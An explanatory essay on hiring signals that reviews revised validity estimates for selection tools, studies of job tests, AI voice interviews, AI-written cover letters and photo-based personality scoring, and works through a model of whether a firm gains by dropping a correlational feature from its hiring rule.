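For decades, personnel psychologists took their validity figures from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that many of those figures were too high. The table compares the old and new estimates, as given in a follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column shows the value that validity should exceed in about nine out of ten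 settings.

| Selection tool | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questions, weighted by data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Biographical questions, weighted by reasoning | – | 0.22 | 0.14 |
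| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In the worked example, the causal input's validity of 0.40 is therefore about as high as a job knowledge test's, and the other signal's 0.30 is about as high as a cognitive ability test's. An incidental signal like browser choice is unlikely to be that predictive. With a validity of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.20 with the causal input, it would be worth only $15 per hire per year. With the same validity but no correlation with the causal input, it would be worth about $345.

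The two rows on biographical questions are the table's closest test of all-features rules. Some employers weight the answers by how well each one predicted performance in past data, whatever the reason, and others by what experts think matters for the job. The data-driven method has a validity of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for the expert method, which suggests that ignoring unexplained correlations can substantially reduce validity. But the two figures come from different sets of studies, with different questions and jobs, so the weighting method may not explain the whole gap.

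Sackett and colleagues also calculated what happens when an employer with six selection tools gives the cognitive ability test no weight. The old estimates implied that validity would fall from 0.66 to 0.46. With the revised estimates, it falls from 0.61 to 0.56. The employer in the worked example would lose about $1,400 per hire per year instead of $5,600. The test has a validity of 0.31 by itself, but the other five tools make up for most of what it provides.

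### The dispute over the estimates

Most of the difference between the old and new figures comes from a correction for range restriction. Employees usually have a narrower range of scores than applicants because employers have turned away many low scorers, and this makes the correlation between scores and performance look weaker. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the scores of those hired have 60% of the spread of all applicants' scores, and the standard correction raises the observed correlation by about two thirds.

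According to Sackett and colleagues, that correction is right for a test that decided who got the job. However, about 80% of validity studies give a new test to current employees, whom the employer hired on some other basis. If that basis correlates with the test at 0.50 or less, the spread of test scores usually remains at least 90% of what it was, and hardly any correction is needed. Earlier reviews had taken large corrections from the minority of studies that followed applicants and applied them to all the rest.

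*A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (Ones and Viswesvaran, 2023) replies that hiring is only one of several things that narrow the range of scores among employees. Employers also dismiss weak performers and promote strong ones out of the job, and some of the best applicants turn down their offers. The paper cites the US Employment Service's large collection of ability-test studies, in which the spread of scores among employees was about two thirds of that in the working population. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) adds that the figure is typically around 70% for ability tests and above 90% for personality tests, so leaving out the correction puts ability tests at a disadvantage. It proposes estimating the spread among applicants by reducing the national figure somewhat.

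Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favour correcting whenever the necessary information exists. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) have since objected to ranking tools against each other when only some of the validities include a correction, in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) published a rebuttal, *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*. Several of the critics defended ability tests again in a paper by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

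The old figure of 0.51 for ability tests looks too high for present-day jobs, although the critics are right that not knowing the applicants' spread is a poor reason to assume that it matched the employees'. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average validity of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. Even if the employees' spread in every sample was only 70% of the applicants', as the critics' figures suggest, correcting for that and for unreliable performance ratings would give only about 0.3. The critics could answer that recent research over-represents unfavourable results, a concern that Ones and Viswesvaran raised about an earlier version of the analysis.

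None of these estimates covers newer inputs, such as games and automatically scored video interviews, which Sackett and colleagues left out because there was not yet enough evidence to pool. An employer using these inputs has to rely largely on its own data, which can be misleading in several ways.

### Outcomes that the employer never sees

The firm in the two-type example has no performance records for applicants it rejects, so if it hires only applicants with the feature, it can't tell from its records whether the feature still predicts performance.

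The distortion is less obvious when the employer hires on a combined score. Take the employer with validities of 0.40 and 0.30 and a correlation of 0.20 between the inputs. It hires the top 20% using the best weights and later examines the records of those it hired. If everything follows a bell curve, the causal input will seem to have a validity of 0.15 and the correlational input 0.09. The correlation between the two inputs among those hired will be −0.47, because anyone hired with a low score on one needed a high score on the other.

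Both inputs look much weaker than they are, so the employer might conclude that neither is worth keeping. But if the employer put these figures into the joint-validity formula, it would overestimate the loss from dropping the correlational input, because the negative correlation makes the inputs seem to overlap less than they do. Joint validity would seem to fall by 0.08, when the true fall is 0.06.

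An employer can detect this problem without any performance data if it keeps the scores of the applicants it rejects. In this example, the spread of the causal input among employees would be 64% of that among applicants, and the correlation between the inputs would have changed sign. The employer can then correct its estimates, or hire a few people from below the cut-off and see how they do, as Xerox could during its pilot.

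### Ratings that favour the input

If an employer measures performance by the ratings of supervisors who favour people with a certain feature, it will mistake the supervisors' prejudice for information about performance, and count it as a loss when the algorithm ignores that feature. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that algorithms are extremely sensitive to the outcome they are built to predict, and that human bias can enter when people choose that outcome.

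The standard statistical correction makes this worse. Supervisors often disagree about the same employee, and random disagreement weakens the correlation between any input and the ratings. Psychologists therefore divide the observed validity by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which measures how closely different supervisors agree. Sackett and colleagues used a reliability of 0.60 in their 2022 estimates, which raises an observed validity of 0.15 to 0.19. But if the 0.15 came entirely from favouritism, the true validity is zero and the correction moves the estimate further from zero. Supervisors who share a prejudice will also agree, so their ratings will seem reliable.

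One sign of favouritism is that the input predicts ratings but not countable outcomes, such as errors, sales or resolved complaints. Suppose staff with a new browser are rated 0.3 points higher than their colleagues on a five-point scale but resolve no more complaints. Their supervisors are rewarding either something the count leaves out, such as helping others, or something they shouldn't reward. The employer can check whether the pattern appears under every supervisor or only a few, and whether it persists when raters don't know who has the new browser.

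Counted outcomes can also mislead. Sales depend on the territory, and the number of complaints an employee resolves depends on which calls they get. If managers give better territories to people they like, the sales figures will contain the same bias as the ratings.

### Weak signals in small samples

Small samples produce strong correlations by chance. Among 50 employees, the minimum that pymetrics used to train a model, an input unrelated to performance will show a correlation stronger than 0.28, positive or negative, about one time in 20. An employer that tries 100 useless inputs should expect about five to look that strong. If it keeps only the inputs that pass this threshold, one with a real validity of 0.10 that passes will look nearly three times as strong as it is.

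Adding an input never makes a model fit worse in the data used to build it, so comparing the fit with and without an input can overstate what the input is worth. With 50 employees and a causal input with a validity of 0.40, an input that adds nothing will seem, on average, to be worth more than $500 per hire per year. The employer can expose the error by testing both versions of the model on people whose records it did not use to build either one. A useless input will then add nothing or make the predictions slightly worse.

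Fifty employees are too few to split in half, so a small employer may do better to combine its own result with evidence from elsewhere. Sackett and colleagues recommend looking for studies of similar jobs and mention a Bayesian method for combining them with local data. Suppose an employer finds a validity of 0.30 among 50 staff, while similar inputs elsewhere average 0.10 and usually fall between 0 and 0.20. Weighting each source by its precision gives an estimate of about 0.17. With that estimate, the estimated loss from dropping the input in the worked example would be about $290 per hire per year instead of $1,640.

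## What happened when employers gained or lost a signal

Calculations of what an input should be worth rely on uncertain estimates. Several economists have instead studied real employers that started using a new signal or lost an old one. Their results can't be averaged into one figure because they measured different things, from how long new staff stayed to how much clients would pay for a better freelancer.

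### Job tests

In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2008) studied a national retail firm whose 1,363 stores switched from informal screening to a job test over a year. They found that people hired with the test stayed longer, with median tenure rising by a little over 10%. If average tenure rose by the same proportion, a store with a fixed number of staff would need to hire about 9% fewer people each year.

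The test had no measurable effect on minority hiring, even though minority applicants scored lower on it, and the gains were about as large among minority hires as among others. Autor told MIT News that there was a "pervasive concern" about a trade-off between such gains and minority hiring. Autor and Scarborough think the most likely reason minority hiring did not measurably fall is that neither the test nor the informal screening used before it was biased.

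To see why that would leave minority hiring unchanged, suppose 40 of every 100 minority applicants and 50 of every 100 other applicants would make good staff. Managers already hire 40 and 50, though they often pick the wrong people. A more accurate test corrects some of those mistakes within each group, but the totals stay the same. The same test would have reduced minority hiring if managers had been hiring 50 from each group, and increased it if they had been hiring only 30 minority applicants. Another employer therefore can't assume it would get the retail chain's result.

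*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) covers 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work but let managers overrule it. The retail study leaves open what managers should do when they disagree with a test. An earlier draft of the 2018 paper (Li, Hoffman and Kahn) describes a staggered introduction across 131 locations, and *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, an ERE article for recruiters, puts the resulting gain in tenure at 15%. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who appeared to overrule the test more often ended up with worse hires.

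A manager's own impression of an applicant adds information, so it shouldn't make hiring worse if the manager uses it properly. But the managers who overruled the test did worse. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule a test out of bias or error, not only because they know something it missed. However, managers weren't randomly assigned to follow or overrule the test, so those who overruled it may also have been worse at training or keeping staff.

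Both studies rely heavily on tenure, an incomplete measure because a mediocre worker can stay for years. They also compare tests with informal judgement, so an employer that already has a good test should expect a smaller gain from adding another. Employers choose job tests to measure traits that matter at work, so the gains from these tests are poor evidence about incidental signals like browser choice.

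### Interviews by AI voice agents

An employer can also learn more about applicants by changing how it collects information. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. All applicants who finished the interview then took the same language and analytical test, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

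The table shows outcomes for everyone assigned directly to one kind of interviewer, including people who never completed the interview.

| Outcome | Human interviewer (13,557 applications) | AI interviewer (40,103 applications) |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 10,000 applications, the AI interviews led to about 80 more people who were still in the job a month later. When Jabarian and Henkel surveyed the company's recruiters, 48% predicted lower retention with the AI and only 13% predicted higher.

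The increase in offers does not seem to have come from recruiters lowering their standards, which should have made the extra hires worse. After an AI interview, 55.6% of offers led to at least a month's employment, compared with 53.1% after a human one. The difference arose because more of the people offered jobs started work. About 82% of those who started in each group lasted the month.

Transcripts suggest that the AI collected more of what recruiters wanted to know. Half of its interviews covered at least 10 of the 14 topics in the guide, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Recruiters also gave more weight to the language test when the AI had done the interview. But recruiters assessed human interviews they had conducted themselves, whereas they only reviewed the AI's. Part of the effect could come from separating the interviewer from the assessor, and an employer could get that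 part without AI by having one recruiter interview and another decide.

A month is a short time to judge a hire. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. They attribute the benefit to consistency, since differences in recruiters' interviewing styles add noise to the information a company collects. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, cautions that the evidence comes from one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.

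### How the cover letter lost its value

Governments sometimes take signals away from employers, for example by banning credit or criminal-record checks. Employers also lost the tailored cover letter as a useful signal because software made it easy to write.

Writing a letter tailored to a coding job doesn't make anyone better at coding. The letter used to indicate ability because, like education in Spence's example, it took able people less effort. Suppose a tailored letter raises a freelancer's expected earnings from an application by $1, and writing it takes a capable coder 60 cents' worth of time but a weaker one $1.50 worth. Only the capable coder writes one. If a chatbot cuts the time to five cents' worth for both, both send one, and employers can no longer use the letter to tell them apart.

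Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether letters had worked this way on Freelancer.com, where clients post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short proposal. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says clients get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so they need some way to choose. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the writer understood the task. If a proposal was nearly identical to another by the same person, they gave it no credit for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying.

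Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Freelancers who put in more effort tended to write better-tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job. After ChatGPT, clients would pay a much smaller premium for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from people who had spent less time on them.

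Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the launch of that tool in April 2023. Only freelancers on certain membership plans could use it, so the researchers compared freelancers with and without access, before and after the launch. Their data cover 5.8 million bids for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs, and they measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between the letter and the job post. Access to the tool increased tailoring, and it most helped freelancers who had previously written generic letters.

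The connection between tailoring and getting a callback (a private chat with the client) then fell by 52%, and the connection with getting an offer disappeared. The connection with callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some applicants who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT, but those who still wrote every word themselves probably got less credit for it. Clients who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly than newcomers.

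Clients gave more weight to reputation instead. Its connection with callbacks grew by 22%, which helps established freelancers and makes it harder for new ones to get started. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many people clients hired, what they paid or how many jobs were completed. Their data end five months after the launch, when freelancers were using the tool for about one bid in six, so a slower effect could have appeared later.

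Experiments elsewhere also find that AI makes written applications less informative, though not worthless. Columbia Business School reports that AI assistance made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less skilled ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most, but mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters, so it did not get those applicants more interviews. It also finds that recruiters valued a good human-written letter more highly when they learned that applicants were using AI.

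### Simulating a market without letters

The Freelancer.com records don't measure ability directly, so Galdin and Silbert used a structural model, a set of equations describing how freelancers and clients make decisions, to work out whether clients ended up with less able people. In the model, able freelancers find it easier to write good proposals, and clients know this but can't observe effort. Galdin and Silbert inferred each freelancer's ability and costs from the bids and effort recorded before ChatGPT.

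In the model, the correlation between a proposal's quality and its writer's ability was 0.55. Reputation and the other facts clients could see explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Clients would pay $97 more for a freelancer at the 80th percentile of ability than for one at the 20th, so they had a lot to gain from identifying the more able freelancers.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without proposals, so clients chose by price and visible characteristics. Clients hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers lost work partly because clients could no longer recognise them, and partly because they tended to have higher costs, which made it harder to compete on price.

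Average pay fell by 5%, and the share of jobs filled fell by 1.5%. Freelancers' total gains from trade fell by 4%, even after counting the time they saved on writing. Clients' gains rose by less than 1%, because lower prices made up for hiring less able workers.

These figures come from a simulated market in which proposals carry no information and everything else is as it was before ChatGPT. In the real market, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks weakened but did not disappear, at least at first. The model's estimates of ability are also based partly on effort, so they could be too low for a good coder who hates writing proposals. In the raw data, the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated drop in pay. But applications per job more than doubled over the same period, which could have lowered bids by itself.

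The small effect on clients may not hold for an employer who ignores the signal alone. Prices fall in the simulation because every client loses the signal at once and freelancers have to compete harder on price. A single client who ignored proposals while everyone else still rewarded them would probably get the same bids as before, and so would hire less able people without paying any less.

### Personality from a photograph

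Employers could add personality scores estimated from photographs, though many people would rather they didn't. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) applied an algorithm to photographs, mostly from LinkedIn, of 96,909 graduates of leading American MBA programmes. It estimates the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Its developers had trained it on photographs of people who had also filled in a personality questionnaire, and its scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.14 to 0.36.

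Guenzel and colleagues compared graduates whose photographs suggested personalities in the best-paid fifth with those in the worst-paid fifth. In their first job after the MBA, the first group's pay was higher by 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women. The gaps were 4.3% and 4.7% after the researchers allowed for race, attractiveness, age, business school and features of the photograph, including whether the person wore glasses. For comparison, the pay gap between Black and White graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women.

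The photo scores correlated only weakly with grades and test scores, so they added information those inputs lacked. Most of the variation in careers still remained unexplained.

The pay figures are estimates. Revelio Labs, which supplied the data, modelled them from facts such as a person's firm, position, industry, location and seniority. The photographs therefore predict what sort of job someone gets, which is of little use to an employer choosing between two applicants for the same job. The pattern could also come from recruiters favouring people who look outgoing. In a 2026 version, Guenzel and colleagues find that people earn more when their traits match the demands of their occupation. This fits a real effect of personality better than favouritism alone, but it still doesn't measure anyone's performance.

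A rough calculation suggests that the photograph would add little to a good screening model. Suppose conscientiousness has a validity of 0.20 in some job and the photograph predicts performance only by revealing it. Even if the photo score and the trait correlate at 0.36, the photograph's validity is 0.36 × 0.20, or about 0.07. Adding the photograph to the causal input in the earlier example, which has a validity of 0.40, would be worth about $180 per hire per year if the two didn't overlap. If the photo score and the trait correlated at only 0.14, it would be worth about $27. A photograph that revealed several traits could be worth more.

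Guenzel and colleagues suggest that applicants may find a photograph harder to manipulate than a questionnaire, though the researchers had to adjust for smiling and signs of digital editing. They also warn that screening applicants by their faces raises concerns about statistical discrimination and personal autonomy. Gizmodo called the work "AI phrenology", after the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

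### How much an employer stands to lose

None of these studies had the same firm hire some people with a causal-only rule and others with an all-features rule. That experiment would give the most direct estimate of the loss, and few researchers have attempted anything like it.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) compares recruiters who had different information about the same applicants. On the recruitment platform micro1, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters then chose a shortlist using the résumé and an automated résumé score, while others also had a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiter had picked whom interviewed everyone on the shortlists. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.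 The shortlists were small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

The AI interview improved predictions more when the other inputs were weak. Aka and colleagues used past records of 4,372 candidates to build models that predicted who would pass the final interview. Given one junior candidate who passed and one who failed, a model using only conventional information ranked the one who passed higher 62% of the time. Adding the AI interview raised this to 79%. For more experienced candidates, whose records already contained more information, the figure rose from 78% to 86%.

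Two of the researchers work at micro1, and the outcome measured was a manager's verdict, not later performance. The AI interview also measures skills that the job uses, so even an employer who rejects merely predictive inputs could reasonably keep it. For one of the jobs, 21% of interviewed applicants had listed a required skill on their résumé but showed no proficiency in it, according to the AI's assessment.

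Providing the extra information also took applicants time, and about three quarters of those micro1 invited never completed the 30- to 40-minute interview. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar requirement for US technology jobs. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, requiring a recorded interview assessed by AI cut the number of applicants who continued by about 53%, and women and the best-qualified applicants were especially likely to drop out. An employer that adds an interview to gain a signal can therefore lose some of the people it hoped to identify.

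The Philippine experiment offers a better example of a purely predictive input. Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a human. Choosing the AI presumably doesn't make anyone worse at customer service, but the choice is evidence about the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from these data to compare employers who use that evidence with employers who ignore it.

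In the model, an employer that lets applicants choose their interviewer but ignores what the choice reveals does worse than one that assigns interviewers at random. It hires more strong applicants but also more weak ones. An employer that secretly takes the choice into account hires much more accurately. Once applicants know that their choice counts, however, the employer gains only slightly, and weaker applicants remain worse off than under random assignment.

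As in the earlier calculations, the loss depends heavily on what else the employer knows. A retail chain that otherwise relies only on informal judgement could see median staff tenure fall by a tenth if it gave up its test, while a firm with a good structured interview and a work sample would probably lose much less. The employer's loss can also be a poor measure of the harm to applicants. In the simulated freelance market, clients gained slightly, while the most able fifth of freelancers lost almost a fifth of their work.

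## What changes when applicants react to the rule

Dropping a predictive input can improve hiring only if applicants react to the change. Able people have less reason to train when a signal already identifies them, so dropping that signal can give them more reason to do so. Wang and colleagues model this reaction in a 2023 *Management Science* paper. They ask whether a firm should tell applicants which inputs its algorithm uses, but their answer also shows when a firm would do better without a correlational feature.

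### The model

A single firm offers a fixed wage and wants to hire only high types. It sees one causal feature, whether an applicant has relevant training, and one correlational feature, such as whether the applicant wears glasses.

The firm with two types of applicant, whose profits appeared earlier, fits this model once it can also see training. As before, the wage is 1, half of the applicants are high types, and 80% of high types and 20% of low types have the correlational feature. Training adds 0.6 to the work of either type, so

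worth = 1.5 × (1 if a high type) + 0.6 × (1 if trained).

A trained high type is worth 2.1. A trained low type is worth 0.6, which is still less than the wage, so the firm never wants to hire someone it knows to be a low type.

Training costs a high type c_H and a low type c_L, and c_H is always smaller than c_L. Applicants pay it whether or not they get the job. The correlational feature costs almost nothing, and it is no cheaper for high types than for low types. Wang chose this assumption because it makes the feature as easy to game as possible, which is the worst case for a firm that reveals what it looks for.

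Under a hidden rule, applicants know that the firm uses a correlational feature and how well it predicts, but they don't know which feature it is, so they can only decide whether to train. The firm then looks at both features and hires. Under a published rule, the firm names the feature first, and applicants can acquire it before they apply.

An outcome is an equilibrium if no applicant could gain by making a different choice about training and the firm could not gain by hiring differently, given what it can correctly infer about who has which features. In the main version of the model, the firm can't commit to a hiring rule in advance, so it hires whoever is worth hiring once it sees the applicants.

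### From a published rule to a causal-only rule

When the firm publishes that it favors applicants with glasses, every applicant gets a pair, since even a slightly better chance of a job is worth the price of plain lenses. The firm can then no longer use glasses to infer an applicant's type and must rely on training alone.

Wang and colleagues do not analyse a firm that deletes the feature from its model, but such a firm would be in the same position as one that publishes its rule. It would see only training, and applicants would know that only training counts. The one difference is that nobody would buy glasses, which saves applicants almost nothing. So a firm that applicants know is following a causal-only rule should earn the same profits as one with a published rule. This holds only if the feature is nearly free and applicants believe the firm.

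### How much training is worth to an applicant

If the rule is hidden and nobody trains, the firm hires the applicants who have the feature and earns the same 0.10 per applicant as in the earlier example. It would also hire anyone who did train, taking them to be a high type.

A high type in this situation already has an 80% chance of being hired. Training would make the job certain, but the extra 20 points are worth only 0.2 at a wage of 1. A low type has a 20% chance without training, so a certain job is worth an extra 0.8. High types therefore skip training whenever

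c_H > (1 − accuracy of the feature) × wage.

This calculation changes when applicants know that the firm uses a causal-only rule. The firm won't hire anybody untrained, because untrained applicants are worth at most 0.75 on average. So training is now worth the full wage of 1 to both types, and high types who used to rely on their glasses have to rely on training instead.

How applicants react depends on what training costs each type. Wang and colleagues divide the possibilities into seven regions. In regions labelled N, the same people train under both rules, and in regions labelled C, switching rules changes who trains. The table gives the regions for this firm, with profits per applicant.

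| Region | Cost to high types | Cost to low types | Who trains, hidden rule | Who trains, published rule | Profit, hidden | Profit, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Above 1 | Above 1 | Nobody | Nobody | 0.10 | 0 |
| N2 | Below 0.2 | Above 1 | High types | High types | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| N3 | Below 0.2 | Below 0.2 | Everyone | Everyone | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| C1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | Nobody | Everyone | 0.10 | 0.35 |
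| C2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Below 0.8 | Half of high types | Everyone | 0.275 | 0.35 |
| C3 | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | High types, 69% of low types | Everyone | 0.4125 | 0.35 |
| C4 | 0.2 to 1 | Above 1 | Nobody | High types | 0.10 | 0.55 |

In N1, training costs more than the job pays, so nobody trains under either rule. When the firm gives up the feature, it loses its only useful information and stops hiring. In N2, training costs high types little but costs low types too much to be worthwhile. The training record alone therefore identifies every high type, and the feature adds nothing.

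In N3, training costs so little that every applicant trains. With a hidden rule, the firm hires only trained applicants who also have the feature, for a profit of 0.4 × 1.1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.40. If the firm ignores the feature, it can't tell trained applicants apart. It hires all of them, since they are worth 1.35 on average, and earns 0.35.

In C3, all the high types train under the hidden rule, but only some of the low types do. If all the low types trained, the firm would hire only trained applicants with the feature, and training would cost a low type more than a 20% chance of a job is worth. If none did, the firm would hire everyone with training, and low types would want to train. In equilibrium, 69% of low types train, and the firm hires every trained applicant with the feature and some of those without it. If the firm drops the feature, the remaining low types also train and its profit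 falls.

In the remaining cases, C1 and C4, nobody trains under the hidden rule because high types can rely on the feature instead. Under a known causal-only rule, everyone trains in C1 and only the high types train in C4, and the firm gains in both cases.

### A mistake in C2

C2 also shows a gain, but it doesn't hold once the low types' incentives are considered. Under the hidden rule, half of the high types and none of the low types are supposed to train. The firm hires everyone who trained and some untrained applicants who have the feature.

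If training costs high types 0.3 and low types 0.5, the firm has to hire 87.5% of the untrained applicants who have the feature to make high types indifferent between training and not training. An untrained low type then has a 17.5% chance of a job, for an expected payoff of 0.175. Training would guarantee a job, for a net payoff of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Low types would therefore train, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

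The same thing happens throughout C2. An untrained low type never has more than a 20% chance of a job, so a guaranteed job is always worth at least 0.8 more than staying untrained, and every low type's training cost in C2 is below 0.8. Both the 2020 version of the model and Wang's dissertation draw C2 this way. The outcome that fits the low types' incentives is the one in C3, where the firm earns 0.4125 with the hidden rule. If that outcome also holds in C2, the firm would lose by giving up the feature there, as it does in C3.

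The correction shrinks the set of cases in which the firm gains but does not affect C1 or C4. It matters more for applicants, because C2 was the only region where Wang and colleagues found that publishing the rule could benefit both the firm and its applicants.

### Better separation or better training

The firm gains for different reasons in C1 and C4. Wang and colleagues tell them apart with a measure they call the degree of separation:

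degree of separation = 1 − [min(untrained high types, untrained low types) + min(trained high types, trained low types)] / all applicants.

This is the share of applicants the firm would classify correctly if it looked only at training and guessed the more common type within each group. With equal numbers of high and low types, it ranges from 0.5, when training is no help in predicting type, to 1, when it predicts type perfectly.

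In C4, the degree of separation rises from 0.5 to 1. The firm gives up a feature that was right 80% of the time and gets a training record that is always right. This explains how an algorithm can become more accurate after applicants learn what is in it, a result Wang and colleagues mention in the abstract of the published paper.

In C1, the degree of separation stays at 0.5, because everyone was untrained before and everyone is trained afterwards. The firm ends up knowing less about its applicants than it did. It hires all of them and loses 0.4 on each low type, but it still earns more overall because each high type now brings in 1.1 instead of 0.5. Wang and colleagues explain C2 the same way, saying that separation worsens from 0.75 to 0.5 but better training makes up for it.

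The gain in C1 therefore depends on how much training improves people's work. If training added less than 0.35 to output, the firm would do better keeping the feature hidden. In C4, the firm would gain even if training added nothing, because it would hire only high types, worth 1.5 each, and earn 0.25 instead of 0.10.

That result is awkward for anyone who favours causal inputs on principle. A course that teaches nothing is a correlational feature, like the credential in Spence's example. It works in C4 because taking the course isn't worthwhile for low types.

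### When a more accurate signal lowers profit

The more accurate a signal is, the less reason high types have to train. An employer may therefore have reason to give up its most accurate signals, even though those seem like the ones it should be most reluctant to lose.

Suppose training costs high types 0.22 and low types 1.2. With a feature that is 75% accurate (75% of high types and 25% of low types have it), training is worth 0.25 to a high type. High types train, low types don't, and the firm earns 0.55. If accuracy rises to 80%, training is worth only 0.20 to high types, so they stop. The firm then has to rely on the feature and earns 0.10. Giving up the feature would raise profit by 0.45 at 80% accuracy, but would not change it at 75%.

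Once able applicants have stopped training, further improvements in accuracy help the firm. Under a hidden rule, the firm earns 0.175 with a 90% accurate feature, and its gain from dropping the feature falls to 0.375. So greater accuracy strengthens the case for dropping a feature only where it leads able applicants not to train.

Applicants decide whether to train based on how accurate they believe the feature is, not how accurate it really is. If training costs a high type 0.15, it is worth doing when the feature is 80% accurate. But a high type who wrongly believes the feature is 90% accurate will expect training to be worth only 0.10 and won't train. Wang finds that a firm can gain more from publishing its rule when applicants overestimate the hidden feature, and that some gains remain even when they underestimate it. Vendors who advertise how much their software can infer about people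 may be encouraging the overestimate.

### Dropping the signal quietly

If an employer removed the feature without saying so, applicants would keep acting as if the hidden rule still applied, and the firm would have less information about the same people.

In C1 and C4, nobody has trained. Without the feature, every applicant looks the same and is worth 0.75 on average, so the firm hires nobody and earns nothing. It earned 0.10 with the feature, and could have earned 0.35 in C1 or 0.55 in C4 by dropping it openly. In N3, profit falls from 0.40 to 0.35, as it does with an announcement. In C3, it stays at 0.4125, because the firm was making no profit on the trained applicants who lacked the feature and can hire them all without losing anything.

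Removing a signal without telling applicants does not raise profit in any of the seven regions. All of the gain comes from what applicants do differently, so they have to know about the removal.

Applicants might eventually work out that the rule has changed, if word gets around that the firm no longer hires untrained people, but they would still need time to train. An employer who announces the change also has to wait for the first trained applicants, and it would forgo 0.10 per applicant in the meantime if it stopped using the feature at once. It could avoid this loss by announcing a date from which only training will count and using the feature until then.

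The firm may also be tempted to announce that it will ignore the feature and then keep using it. In C1, suppose everyone trains because they believe the firm, and nobody has copied the feature because they think it no longer matters. The feature then still predicts, so the firm could earn 0.40 instead of 0.35 by secretly hiring only trained applicants who have it. If applicants suspected this, low types would stop training, because it costs them 0.8 or more and might give them only a 20% chance of a job. Publishing the feature's name solves this problem, because once everyone has copied the feature, it no longer predicts and the firm gains nothing by using it secretly. An employer that only promises to ignore a feature may need something more, such as an outside audit, to make the promise believable.

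### What applicants gain and lose

Applicants often end up worse off when the firm publishes its rule. In C4, suppose training costs high types 0.5 and low types 1.2. Under the hidden rule, a high type has an 80% chance of a job without paying for training, which is worth 0.80, and a low type's chance is worth 0.20. Under a causal-only rule, high types are certain to get the job but pay for training, which leaves them with 0.50, and low types get nothing.

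Both types lose in C1 as well. With training costs of 0.5 and 0.9, the payoff falls from 0.80 to 0.50 for high types and from 0.20 to 0.10 for low types, even though the firm now hires all of them. They bear the whole cost of the training, and the wage doesn't rise with their better work.

Applicants gain in N3 and C3. Most were training anyway, and some weren't hired because they lacked a feature they couldn't identify. Once the firm can't use that feature, training is enough to get hired. In N1, everyone loses because the firm stops hiring.

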